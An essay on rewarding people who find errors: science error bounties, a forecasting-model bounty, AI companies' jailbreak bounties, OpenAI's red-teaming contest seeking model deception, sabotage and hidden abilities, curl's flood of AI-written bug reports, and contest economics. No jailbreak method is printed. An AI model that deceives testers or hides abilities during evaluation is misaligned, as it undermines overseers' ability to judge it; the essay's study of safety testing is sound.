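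ERROR had 250,000 francs to spend over four years and aimed to check more than 100 papers, which leaves at most 2,500 francs per paper. A review that earned the full fee and bonus would cost 3,500 francs, so the money would cover only 71 such reviews, even with nothing set aside for the authors or for running the project. ERROR can therefore afford its target only if most of the papers don't contain mistakes disastrous enough to earn the full bonus.

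Large bonuses for serious errors discourage reviewers from collecting misprints, but they also give a reviewer a reason to describe a modest error as a fatal one, which could earn the reviewer 2,500 francs more. Payment by severity also requires both sides to agree on how much an error matters, while a flat rate only requires them to agree that something is wrong. Titotal and the AI 2027 authors disagreed most about how much the errors mattered.

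### What paying the authors buys

The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific ERRORs* (2024) reported that the authors' bonus, like the reviewer's, depends on the extent of the errors found. Authors still get a bonus when the reviewer finds only minor errors. An author who put a number in the wrong column therefore loses nothing by admitting it, and gets paid for helping the reviewer find it.

The sums are unlikely to persuade a professor who is afraid of a retraction, but they give authors something for the time they spend providing the data, code and answers a reviewer needs to repeat an analysis. Elson's favourite example is a paper on government debt and economic growth by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. Thomas Herndon found errors in it when he tried to reproduce the results. Reinhart and Rogoff gave him their data and admitted the errors, but maintained that their overall conclusion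 was sound. Nature reported Elson's view that nobody might ever have found the mistakes if Herndon hadn't happened to try. Herndon might also have missed them if Reinhart and Rogoff had refused to share their data.

titotal needed nobody's permission, because the AI 2027 authors had put their code online. Much other AI safety work is less open. A company's report on the dangers of its new model may rely on tests that outsiders can't repeat, using versions of the model that they can't obtain. Offering strangers $100 per error in such a report would mostly turn up inconsistencies in the text. To find the rest, the company would have to give the reviewer access, as ERROR's authors do. (Bounties for defeating a company's safeguards avoid this problem, because the claimant can demonstrate the flaw on the product itself.)

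### Who decides that it is an error

At the AI Futures Project, the people who made the mistakes decided which ones to pay for. They had good reason to be generous, since $500 is a small price for looking open to criticism. They first defended the curve Johnson had attacked, then paid him. As judges, they also decided what the errors meant. They agreed that the model contained mistakes, disagreed that it was "bad", and concluded that its most disputed assumption deserved more weight. They may be right, but the bounty doesn't provide an independent opinion.

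At ERROR, the project itself, rather than the reviewer or the author, recommends what should happen to a paper, including whether a journal should retract it. The reviewer's bonus depends on that recommendation. This protects the reviewer from authors who won't admit a mistake, and the authors from a reviewer who wants a bigger bonus. It also takes more people, because someone who neither wrote nor reviewed the paper has to understand it well enough to settle the dispute. In AI forecasting, most people who could do that already know the authors.

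It would be cheaper to let the authors pay for the errors they accept and send only disputed claims to an outsider. The AI Futures Project already did something similar for its bets. If titotal had been able to ask a neutral modeller whether the curve was defensible, readers would have learned more than they did from two long posts by people who disagreed.

ERROR hasn't yet shown that its more elaborate system is worth the money. In a 2026 talk abstract, Elson and colleagues still listed estimating the benefits and costs of paying for error detection as one of the project's goals. The answer will depend heavily on a few papers. Spending 250,000 francs on a hundred reviews would be a poor use of money if they found only misprints, but it could be justified by a single review that stopped other scientists from spending years on a false result.

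Some people want to extend the idea to machine learning. *The case for a bug bounty in ML* praises ERROR but describes it as designed for psychology, with authors who volunteer, a small pool of trusted reviewers, and material that is mostly text and statistics. Machine-learning researchers often publish code, which a stranger can run without joining a pool of reviewers, as Johnson did, changing only one number.

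## Bounties for breaking a laboratory's safeguards

A failure of an AI company's safeguards can be as easy to demonstrate as the flaw Peter Johnson found in the AI 2027 model. If a company says its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon and a stranger gets it to help, the company and the stranger don't need to argue about whether the safeguards failed.

Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks in 2024, and OpenAI announced one in 2025. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give answers its developer has tried to block, and a universal one works on a wide range of forbidden questions. Companies pay more for universal jailbreaks because someone planning a weapon would need answers to many questions.

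### One method for every question

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of safeguards it hadn't yet released. It gave participants ten questions that the model should refuse, and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and none found a method that worked on all ten questions. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier, their time was worth more than $180,000, over twelve times the maximum payment.

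A public challenge with eight levels followed in 2025. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for software firms, published the results in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The 339 participants had over 300,000 chats with the model, and four teams earned a total of $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with a "borderline-universal" one. The other two needed several different jailbreaks.

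| Bounty | Condition for the full reward | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024, unreleased safeguards | Detailed answers to all ten set questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, 2025, ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5 | One prompt that gets answers to all ten set questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026, GPT-5.5 | One prompt that gets answers to all five set questions | $25,000, later $50,000 |
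| Anthropic, March 2026, ongoing | A new universal jailbreak, tested on set questions about biology | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026, ongoing, starting with GPT-5.6 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge | $50,000 |

When the condition for winning a bounty is set in advance, a participant can usually tell before submitting whether she has met it, so she has less reason to send in a hopeful guess. The company can also repeat her attempt to see whether it works.

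These bounties still require some judgement. In the public challenge, someone had to decide that one team's method was only borderline. Someone also has to judge whether the model's answers are accurate and detailed enough to be dangerous, which takes a specialist when the questions are about biology. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers payment on a sliding scale, which the company applies using an internal grading rubric and its own discretion.

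The two companies have also differed over who gets paid. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* offered the same sums, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again reserved the main reward for the first success. This makes the bounty a race, because someone who finishes a day late with a completely different method can't claim the main reward. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so it could pay both the first person and the later one.

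OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people took part in these bounties or how much it paid them. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether an unclaimed $25,000 prize means that the safeguards are strong or that few people tried. The 3,000 hours that Anthropic reported make its first result much more informative.

### Limits on entry and publication

Both companies now choose their participants. OpenAI (2026) asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and requires those it accepts to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also requires one. Its participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but may not reveal the test questions or name other participants. They need the company's permission to reveal a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem. Anthropic may use or publish whatever they submit.

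Anthropic keeps this secret for good reasons, since the questions point to dangerous knowledge and a published universal jailbreak would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. But the secrecy prevents anyone else from checking the company's decisions. When titotal and the AI 2027 authors disagreed about how serious an error was, readers could look at the code and judge for themselves. A participant who thinks Anthropic has graded her jailbreak too low can't show anyone the evidence. The company could let an outside specialist, bound by the same agreement, hear appeals.

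### A contest with $50,000 prizes

OpenAI used a contest to find flaws that it hadn't described in advance. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On the same day it opened a red-teaming challenge with a $500,000 prize fund on Kaggle, a data-science competition site (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025).

The rules, by Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025), in *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, divided the money into ten prizes of $50,000. Teams had three weeks to submit up to five flaws each, such as deception, sabotage or hiding abilities during a test. For each flaw, judges gave marks from 0 to 10 on five scales:

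- how severe the harm would be
- how many people it would affect
- how new the finding was
- how reliably someone else could reproduce it
- how much the team's method would teach other testers

Two of OpenAI's five scales measured how much a flaw would matter, which AI-Plans had never asked its judges to assess. OpenAI also described what the marks meant. A 5 for severity required serious harm, such as exposing sensitive personal data, and a 10 for breadth required a flaw that could affect billions of people. These descriptions should have made different judges' marks easier to compare, although OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the marks.

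The contest attracted over 5,900 participants and more than 600 submissions, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from a German machine-learning research centre. Fewer than 2% of submissions could win money, compared with 4% in the Open Philanthropy contest and 9% in the EA one. A team that finished eleventh instead of tenth missed out on $50,000. Nils Durner, who received an honourable mention, wrote in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that he got "honors & swag".

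The panel had seven judges and 16 days. If every team had submitted the maximum of five flaws, there would have been at least 3,000 to assess. Spending half an hour on each would have taken 1,500 hours, or more than 13 hours a day for every judge. Many teams probably submitted fewer, and the organisers may have rejected weak entries before the panel saw them, but it's unlikely that two judges closely examined each flaw.

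Durner wrote in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that organisers and jurors from frontier laboratories had volunteered their time for the contest, which offered entrants half a million dollars. He may not have known each juror's arrangements. Three of the seven jurors worked for OpenAI and could have judged during working hours. Others came from Anthropic, Apollo Research (which tests AI systems for deception) and the UK's AI Security Institute.

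His own entry shows that a demonstration can need careful checking too. He found that results varied greatly between the companies hosting the model, and even from one run to the next. After the contest, he corrected a chart whose wrong baseline had reversed the direction of one result. The jury had praised a different part of his work, so the mistake may not have affected the award.

### Paying for recorded successes

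An organiser can avoid much of this judging by having a computer record each success and paying according to the record. Learn Prompting, which runs a series of jailbreaking competitions called HackAPrompt, did this with most of the $50,000 in one round. It set aside $15,000 for successful jailbreaks of any kind and $20,000 for those that used the fewest tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Only the remaining $15,000, for the funniest, strangest and most unusual entries, depended on taste.

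Paying for successes from a fixed pool also protects the organiser's budget, since each success is worth less as more people succeed. If $15,000 were split equally among 1,500 successful jailbreaks, each jailbreak would earn $10. To avoid sending many small payments around the world, Gray Swan, a company whose online arena invites people to break AI systems, pays participants only once their total winnings exceed $100. Smaller amounts roll over to later competitions. This reduces administration and gives people a reason to come back, but someone who wins $40 and never returns is not paid.

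Gray Swan sometimes has judges choose prizewinners instead of relying only on measured results. Its *DEF CON 33 Prizes* lists four prizes of $250 for an event at a hackers' conference. One was for the successful attack that used the fewest tokens, and judges were to choose the most elegant, most persuasive and most creative attacks for the other three. The company avoided prizes for speed because participants needed stickers to get access, which would have made a race unfair.

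### The flood of reports to curl

Most software bounties still need a person to read each report. curl, a free program for transferring data, has about thirty billion installations, including in phones and cars. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended its cash bounty on 31 January 2026 after a year of worthless reports, many of them written by AI.

The curl bug bounty had worked well for years, leading to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards since 2019, an average of about $1,150 each. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) says that more than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. Stenberg also complained of people who exaggerated their findings and argued endlessly about them, but rarely helped to fix anything.

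AI had made reports easy to write, but checking them still took work. Suppose that writing a convincing report takes ten hours, worth $600. With a reward of $1,150, writing one makes financial sense only if the writer thinks it has at least a 52% chance of being right. If an AI model can produce one in ten minutes, worth $10, a chance below 1% is enough. The effort of writing used to discourage people from submitting guesses, which protected the maintainers without any work on their part.

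Checking remained expensive. In Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours. Some of them had only three hours a week for curl. If *p* is the share of reports that are genuine, the checking cost for each real vulnerability is

r × h × w / p

using the same symbols as the formula for judging cost. With 3.5 readers, half an hour each and $60 an hour, one report costs $105 to check. When 15% of reports are genuine, that comes to $700 per real vulnerability, but at 5% it is $2,100, well above the average reward. If every reader needs three hours, it is $12,600. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards, but the maintainers had to do the checking.

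Money can't fully explain the false reports. Stenberg thought the marketing of AI tools had misled many of the senders into believing they were helping. Reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which are also free software projects that pay bounties, did not rise meaningfully over the same year. Stenberg couldn't explain why curl had a bigger problem.

Reports dropped sharply in February, but Stenberg had also moved reporting from HackerOne to another site, so he couldn't tell how much of the drop was due to the lack of rewards. He wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that he would return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

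The junk reports didn't come back. By April, curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all of them written with AI, and 15% to 16% were genuine, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). When a reader asked what he had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), said the project had changed nothing and the tools had improved. Maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they had seen the same trend. Ending the rewards may have helped curl in February, but it doesn't explain an improvement that so many other projects also saw.

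Better reports didn't reduce the work. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had become worried about his hours. If 3.5 people each spend half an hour on a report, seven reports a week take about 12 person-hours to check. If they each spend three hours, the total is about 74. A genuine report then needs a fix and a public explanation. The project later announced that from 26 October 2026 it would ask people to submit less serious vulnerabilities publicly. This was meant to let others help assess the flaws, but it would also let attackers see them sooner.

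Critique contests could face the same problem. If AI-Plans again offered prizes for adding the most critiques, someone could use a current AI model to enter hundreds in an afternoon. The rule that excluded critiques with negative votes would work only if enough people read the entries.

### Making false reports more expensive

One remedy is a deposit that the organiser returns if the report is genuine. With a reward R, a deposit D and a writing cost c, submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above

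(c + D) / (R + D)

If a report costs $10 to write and earns $1,150 when accepted, submitting it is profitable on average once its chance of acceptance exceeds a threshold of just under 1%. Requiring a $50 deposit, forfeited if the report is rejected, raises that threshold to 5%. This would discourage careless guesses but would hardly deter an expert who has tested her finding.

Stenberg considered charging for reports but decided against it. He expected international payments and disputed charges to create more work, and feared that a fee would keep out people with real findings. Curl never charged a fee, so we can't tell from its experience whether a deposit would have worked. A deposit looks less promising for small bounties on written work. If the $100 reward for an error in AI 2027 required a $50 deposit, that would deter anyone who thought the authors were less than 40% likely to agree,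 including critics who are sure they're right but expect the authors to be stubborn.

Reputation scores did little to protect curl from invalid reports. HackerOne lowers a user's score after an invalid report, which worries experienced users, but a new user can open another account. Stenberg later wanted limits on how often someone could report, a minimum age for accounts, and information on how people had behaved towards other projects. A minimum age would slow down anyone replacing a ruined account, but it would also delay honest newcomers.

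Anthropic and OpenAI screen people before they can submit reports. This probably keeps out most careless reports, but neither company appears to have published the share of submissions it rejects, so it's hard to compare their approach with an open bounty. People without a known employer or track record also have the hardest time getting an invitation, and most of curl's reports come from people its maintainers don't know.

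It may be better to make submitters do more of the checking. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts published with it, Stenberg asks people to include a program that triggers the flaw, because the maintainers otherwise have to write one. curl already does something similar with proposed code changes. About 200 automated jobs test each change, and nobody needs to look at it until it passes. An organiser could require a program like this from anyone who claims to have found a bug in a forecasting model. An essay arguing that an alignment plan won't work can't be tested by running a program, so somebody still has to read it.

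## How the size and division of prizes affect entries

Somebody has to read every essay, so an organiser needs some idea of how many people a prize will attract and how hard they'll work for it. In a simple model called a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock, each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Someone who does a tenth of all the work has a one-in-ten chance of winning. *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests* describes Tullock's version as one in which risk-neutral players bid simultaneously for one prize. Risk-neutral people care only about their average winnings, so a one-in-ten chance of $100 is worth $10 to them.

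### What a prize is worth to twenty people

Call the prize V. Suppose one entrant puts in effort worth x dollars and everyone else together puts in Y. On average she gains

V × x / (x + Y) − x

She should keep working until another dollar of effort adds exactly one dollar to her expected prize, which happens when

V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1

If all n entrants are alike, each spends the same x, so Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Substituting these gives

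x = V(n − 1) / n²

With a $500 prize, each entrant spends $23.75 if there are 20 entrants and about $12.19 if there are 40. Total spending rises only from $475 to $487.50, so the organiser has twice as many entries to read, each with about half as much work in it.

Doubling the prize doubles everyone's effort if the number of entrants stays the same. But if the bigger prize also attracts twice as many people, each of the 40 entrants spends $24.38, hardly more than before, so the organiser gets twice as many entries of about the same quality.

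At the $60 an hour assumed earlier, $23.75 pays for 24 minutes. The first AI-Plans contest called for ten days of work and had a $500 pool. It drew about 20 sign-ups, some before the money was secured. Its entrants must have wanted something besides the prize, such as a reputation, feedback from researchers or a chance to think about a subject they enjoyed, none of which the model includes.

It also leaves out the cost of getting started. After subtracting the cost of their effort, the 20 entrants gain only V/n² each on average, or $1.25. If reading the rules and the plan takes half an hour, and that time is worth $30, a fifth person would lose money on average by joining four others. Doubling the prize to $1,000 would make entry worthwhile for only one more person.

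People may also misjudge their chances. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models entrants who think their effort counts for more than it does. If each of the 20 people competing for $500 thinks her work counts double, then by the same reasoning she puts in about $43 worth of effort. With only two entrants, the mistake reduces each person's effort from $125 to $111, because both believe they are comfortably ahead.

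The model's most serious omissions for critique contests are differences in skill between entrants and the value of the single best entry. Forty shallow objections may be worth less than one that shows a plan can't work.

### One large prize or several

In 1902 the scientist Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between the first and second prizes in a competition, and proposed a ratio of 3 to 1. AI-Plans used a ratio of 1.6 to 1, and the EA contest used 4 to 1 for its top two tiers. The best ratio depends on what the organiser is trying to achieve, which Galton didn't specify.

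Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, assumed that the organiser wants as much total effort as possible. In their model, unlike in the raffle, the entrant who makes the most effort always wins. Entrants are risk-neutral and differ in ability, and each knows her own ability but not her rivals'. They found that the best way to split the prize money depends on how the burden of effort grows as entrants do more of it.

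The organiser should put all the money into one first prize if an entrant finds the tenth hour of work as hard as the first (a linear cost of effort), or if later hours are easier, perhaps because she has already done the reading (a concave cost). Several prizes may be better if each hour is harder than the last (a convex cost), as it is for someone who writes after work and starts losing sleep.

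Suppose an organiser moves $50 from the first prize to the second. Average entrants try harder because they have a chance of coming second, but the most able ease off because they now lose less by missing first place. Moldovanu and Sela proved that when effort costs are linear or concave, meaning each extra hour is no harder than the last, the organiser loses more effort from the most able than she gains from the others, whatever the mix of abilities. When costs are convex, each extra hour is harder than the last. The most able may already be working so much that a smaller first prize reduces their effort only a little, while average entrants can still add hours fairly easily.

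*Effort-Maximizing Contests* extends the result to contests with very many entrants. If each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, and the first is almost no burden, the organiser may do best by giving a prize to nearly everyone.

Many critics of AI safety work write in time left over from a job or a degree, so each extra hour is probably harder to spare than the last. They may also dislike risking weeks of work on a small chance of winning. Both would be reasons for an organiser who wants the most total effort to offer several prizes, even though the simplest version of the theory recommends a single one.

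### More rivals in software contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested the effect of extra rivals using 9,661 small contests on TopCoder, a site where programmers compete to solve problems. TopCoder divides entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people and gives them 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a computer scores their solutions. Nearly all the rooms had 15 to 20 people, partly because some who signed up never appeared. The researchers compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for the skill of their members.

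Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by about five points. The typical average was 283, so a room of 20 would score about 9% lower than a room of 15. The raffle model predicts a 24% fall in effort for the same increase, though a score isn't a direct measure of effort.

Extra rivals reduce each entrant's effort, but they also give the organiser more chances of getting one exceptional answer. The extra chances outweighed the lost effort, and the winning score rose, when problems combined several branches of knowledge and nobody could be sure which approach would work. For more standard problems, the lost effort mattered more. Checking the sums in a forecast is a fairly standard problem, which a few careful people may do better than a crowd. Open entry makes more sense for finding something everyone has overlooked in an alignment plan, which is more like the uncertain kind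 of problem.

Having more entrants may not discourage the best critics. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 people whom TopCoder had randomly assigned to contests. Most did worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled did better. One explanation, from *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, is that a strong competitor has to work harder to win when there are more entrants, because their best rival is likely to be better.

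TopCoder also rewards people for finding errors. After the programming ends, entrants have 15 minutes to examine one another's code. Anyone who finds a test that breaks a rival's program gains 50 points, and anyone who tries and fails loses 25. An attempt is therefore worthwhile only if the entrant thinks it has at least a one-in-three chance of succeeding. A critique contest with paired debates could copy this rule, which would shift more of the checking to entrants and discourage careless objections.

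Cash may have had little to do with how well people performed. Only about a third of these TopCoder contests offered any, and the company's executives told Boudreau and colleagues that they saw little difference without it, an impression the researchers didn't test. Employers such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some applicants to get a TopCoder rating, so a good result could be valuable without a prize.

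### One prize against ten

Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, ran an experiment on how to divide a prize pool. They recruited 184 students and technology workers in Baja California, Mexico, for a weekend contest to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories get good medical equipment. After people had signed up, alone or in teams, the researchers randomly assigned them to compete for either a single $15,000 prize or ten prizes totaling the same amount: $6,000, $3,000, $1,500, $900 and six of $600.

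About a third of the entrants in each group submitted something, so the single prize didn't noticeably discourage people from finishing. Six industry experts judged the entries and ranked those from the single-prize group almost 25% higher for novelty, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Those entries also ranked higher overall, but that difference could easily have been luck.

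These results rest on only 42 submissions. The researchers cared most about novelty, and they found no advantage on the other four measures. In a critique contest, a novel objection is worth less if it is false.

The experiment also couldn't show how the split affects who enters, because people signed up before they knew the prizes. In a survey, most said they preferred several prizes, including the winner of the $15,000. An organiser who advertises a single prize may lose people who would have worked just as hard once they had joined.

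### Payments too small to motivate

An organiser can pay too little as well as too much. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave 160 students in Israel a 50-question test. They paid everyone 60 shekels for turning up, then offered groups different amounts for each correct answer, starting at a tenth of a shekel (about three US cents). In another experiment, pairs of school students collected money for charity, and some could keep a share of it.

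| Task | No payment | Small payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: average correct answers | 28.4 | 23.1 (0.1 shekel each) | 34.7 (1 shekel each); 34.1 (3 shekels each) |
| Charity: average shekels collected per pair | 239 | 154 (1% share) | 219 (10% share) |

In both experiments, people did worse for a tiny payment than for none. Raising the payment from one shekel to three did not change the test results, so increasing a reward can stop helping once people are already trying.

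The evidence that small payments do harm is weaker than its fame suggests. If payment made no difference, gaps as large as those between the unpaid and lowest-paid groups would still arise by chance nearly 10% of the time. Much of the effect on the test came from people who hardly tried. Eleven of the 40 students on the smallest payment got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the 40 unpaid students. When Gneezy and Rustichini excluded these students, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

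One possible explanation is that offering money can suggest a task is dull or very hard (Dessi and Rustichini, 2011). A $50 honourable mention for a week's work might give that impression, but unlike the test payments, it also carries some honour. The experiment gives organisers more reason to worry about paying everyone a few dollars than about offering a modest prize. They might misjudge this, since 46 of 53 students choosing a payment for someone else picked the tenth of a shekel over nothing, although it came out of their own earnings.

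Differences between students affected scores more than payment did. According to a reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News, the best and worst students at each of the two higher rates were 34 correct answers apart, while the medians of any two payment groups differed by at most 13. If critics vary as much, an organiser may gain more by persuading one very good person to enter than by doubling the prizes.

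### A higher price for serious flaws

The best recent evidence on paying people to find errors comes from Google, which in July 2024 raised its top reward for security flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. It left rewards for its least sensitive products unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after.

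Before Google raised its rewards, it received about 1.5 flaws a month through reports that its reviewers considered exceptionally good. Afterwards it received 4.7 a month, and the average payment for one rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase, each additional flaw cost Google about $16,800, which is more than the average payment because Google also paid more for flaws it would have received anyway. The number of flaws that reviewers rated as highly severe rose by only 55%, though the average payment for them more than tripled.

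The number of newcomers each month didn't rise, but a few of them were unusually productive, and experienced participants turned to more valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that many participants find a flaw by accident and report it for almost any reasonable sum, while a smaller group looks for flaws for a living and goes where the pay is best, so higher rewards mostly affect the professionals.

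Google didn't vary the rewards at random, so something else that changed that July could explain the results. Two of its other bounty programmes, whose rewards stayed the same, showed no significant change over the period, which makes that less likely. The data also end in 2024, before bounty programmes began receiving large numbers of worthless reports made with AI tools.

People looked harder for the flaws whose rewards had risen most, which is the most useful finding for critique contests. An organiser with an extra $1,000 should probably add it to the reward for overturning a plan's main argument instead of paying more for every numerical error.

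Higher rewards also need judges who can recognise better work. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, which found that larger bonuses work if people believe that trying harder will improve their results. The raffle model also predicts less effort when judging is inconsistent. If doing four times the work only doubles your share of the tickets, each of the 20 people competing for $500 would spend $11.88 instead of $23.75. At AI-Plans, where judges gave the same critique 9 and 4 for accuracy, better judging might have increased effort as much as a bigger prize.

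### Choosing a split to suit the aim

Economists distinguish between getting the most total work and getting the best single entry (for example, Yoon, 2014, *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*). The organiser of a critique contest may also want to find as many different flaws as possible.

Maximising total effort is a sensible aim if the contest is mainly a way to train people, because someone who learns to read a plan critically has gained something even if her entry is poor. Several modest prizes suit this aim, since they give entrants of middling ability a reason to finish. Maximising effort is a bad aim for an organiser who only wants the criticism, because she has to read all the work she encourages.

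If the organiser wants one excellent critique, a large first prize is more promising. The Mexican experiment gives some support for this, at least where originality matters. But the judges have to be able to recognise the best entry. If AI-Plans had given its whole $1,000 to one winner in December, the judge whose score of 0 kept an entry out of first place would have decided who got all of it. When judges disagree that much, several prizes protect good entrants from bad luck. The organiser could also spend some of the money on more readings of the finalists' entries, or commission a critic whose work she already trusts.

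An organiser who wants to find many different flaws should pay for each distinct one, and pay more for those that matter most. Ranking whole essays works badly for this purpose, because an essay with one important new point and nine familiar ones may lose to a better-written essay with nothing new. The organiser then has no way to pay for the new point.

### Twenty people finding the same flaw

More entrants improve the chance of an exceptional result only if they try different things. A participant in one of TopCoder's harder problems said that almost everybody had solved it differently. Critics' entries are often less varied. A judge in the EA contest, for example, kept seeing the same points.

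Suppose 20 people read a plan that has one obvious flaw and one hidden flaw. Each has a 90% chance of noticing the obvious flaw and a 5% chance of noticing the hidden one. The organiser can expect about 18 people to describe the obvious flaw, and there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that nobody will mention the hidden one.

A prize for the best critique can make this worse. The obvious flaw is the safer subject because the judges will probably accept that it's real. An entrant can then hope to win by explaining it better than everyone else, whereas searching for the hidden flaw may take a week and produce nothing. Entrants can't see one another's drafts, so the 18 people writing about the obvious flaw don't know how many others chose it.

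Paying only the first person to report each flaw ends duplicate payments but rewards haste. For example, one critic might spot a mistake in a forecast and immediately send in two sentences about it, while another notices it the same day but spends a week working out that it moves the forecast by three years. The organiser would pay only the first critic, so next time the second would also send in two sentences, and somebody else would have to work out whether the mistake matters.

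A better rule may be to set a deadline and divide each flaw's reward equally among everyone who reports it by then. If each flaw is worth $100, the 18 people who describe the obvious one get $5.56 each, while someone who is the only person to report the hidden one gets the full $100. Entrants then have no reason to rush and are rewarded for looking where others aren't. The organiser can also promise an extra sum for the best account of how much a flaw matters, so that the week's work on the forecast earns something.

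Someone would still have to decide which reports describe the same flaw. Google's staff already merge reports that have the same underlying cause. This is harder with written arguments, because two critics may object to the same paragraph for different reasons, and both will insist that their points are distinct. Payments of $5.56 might also annoy people more than no payment at all. If the plan is long enough, it may be simpler to give each critic a different section to check, which prevents most of the duplication.

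### What the entry counts can't show

None of the AI-Plans, EA or Open Philanthropy contests assigned prize levels at random, so their entry counts can't show how prize size affected entries. Open Philanthropy offered almost twice as much as the EA contest paid out and received 135 entries, while the EA contest received 341. The contests also differed in subject, rules and publicity, so the gap isn't good evidence that larger prizes put people off.

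No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the prizes for criticising plans or arguments. One would be cheap to run, with prizes totalling $2,500. An organiser could take 20 alignment plans of similar length, choose ten at random to carry a $200 reward for the best critique, and give the others a $50 reward. She would then count the distinct, valid flaws that people found in each plan. Some critics would abandon the $50 plans for the $200 ones, so the result would exaggerate what she could gain by raising every prize. To avoid that, she could copy Graff Zivin and Lyons by assigning people at random after they had signed up, and let each person work only on plans with one size of reward.

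## Should judges be paid?

Paying judges would probably get contests judged faster and by a wider range of people. Academic journals have tested payment, and their results give little reason to think that paying would improve individual judges' decisions. In a small contest, fair fees could cost more than the prizes.

### What fair fees would cost

If each reading takes half an hour and a judge's hour is worth $50, a little less than the $60 assumed so far, the EA panel's roughly 800 readings would cost $20,000, a sixth of the prize money. Three readings of each of the 11 finalists in the first AI-Plans contest would cost $825, more than the whole prize pool of $500. The reading time and hourly rate are both guesses, and the organisers didn't publish their judges' hours.

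| Time per reading | Value of an hour | EA contest (800 readings) | AI-Plans finalists (33 readings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $25 | $5,000 | $206 |
| 30 minutes | $50 | $20,000 | $825 |
| 30 minutes | $150 | $60,000 | $2,475 |
| 2 hours | $50 | $80,000 | $3,300 |
| 8 hours | $50 | $320,000 | $13,200 |

If judges were paid $50 an hour, their fees would exceed the EA prizes only if each reading took more than three hours, but would exceed the AI-Plans prizes after just 18 minutes per reading. A critique takes about as long to read whether the winner gets $200 or $20,000, so judges' fees would be highest relative to prize money in the contests with the smallest prizes.

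Half an hour is probably optimistic, since most people need about 20 minutes just to read 5,000 words, which leaves ten to check the argument. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in economics and policy, estimates in its *Grant Proposal* that a journal review in these fields takes roughly a full day, and says it pays $350 to $450 per evaluator. For an eight-hour day, that is $44 to $56 an hour, so $50 seems a reasonable rate for academics.

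The Unjournal spends around $1,700 on a pair of evaluations, including management, overheads and author incentives. The evaluators' fees are only about half of that. A contest organiser may also need to budget for someone to find the judges, send them entries and chase those who are late.

### When journals paid their reviewers

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on paying contest judges. Journals are the nearest comparison, since their reviewers are also busy experts who assess other people's work, usually without pay.

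In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) randomly assigned 1,500 reviewers at the Journal of Public Economics to four groups: one had six weeks to report, one had four weeks, one had four weeks and was offered $100 for meeting the deadline, and one was told that the journal would publish how long they took. The $100, paid as a gift card, cut the median review time by eight days, with little or no effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. The shorter deadline, which cost nothing, also made reviewers substantially faster.

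Cotton, Alam and colleagues, in *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, tested a larger payment at *Critical Care Medicine*. From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal alternated every two weeks between offering $250 for a completed review and offering nothing. It sent 715 invitations. People were barely more likely to accept a paid invitation, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. But 50% of the paid invitations led to a finished review, compared with 42% of the unpaid ones.

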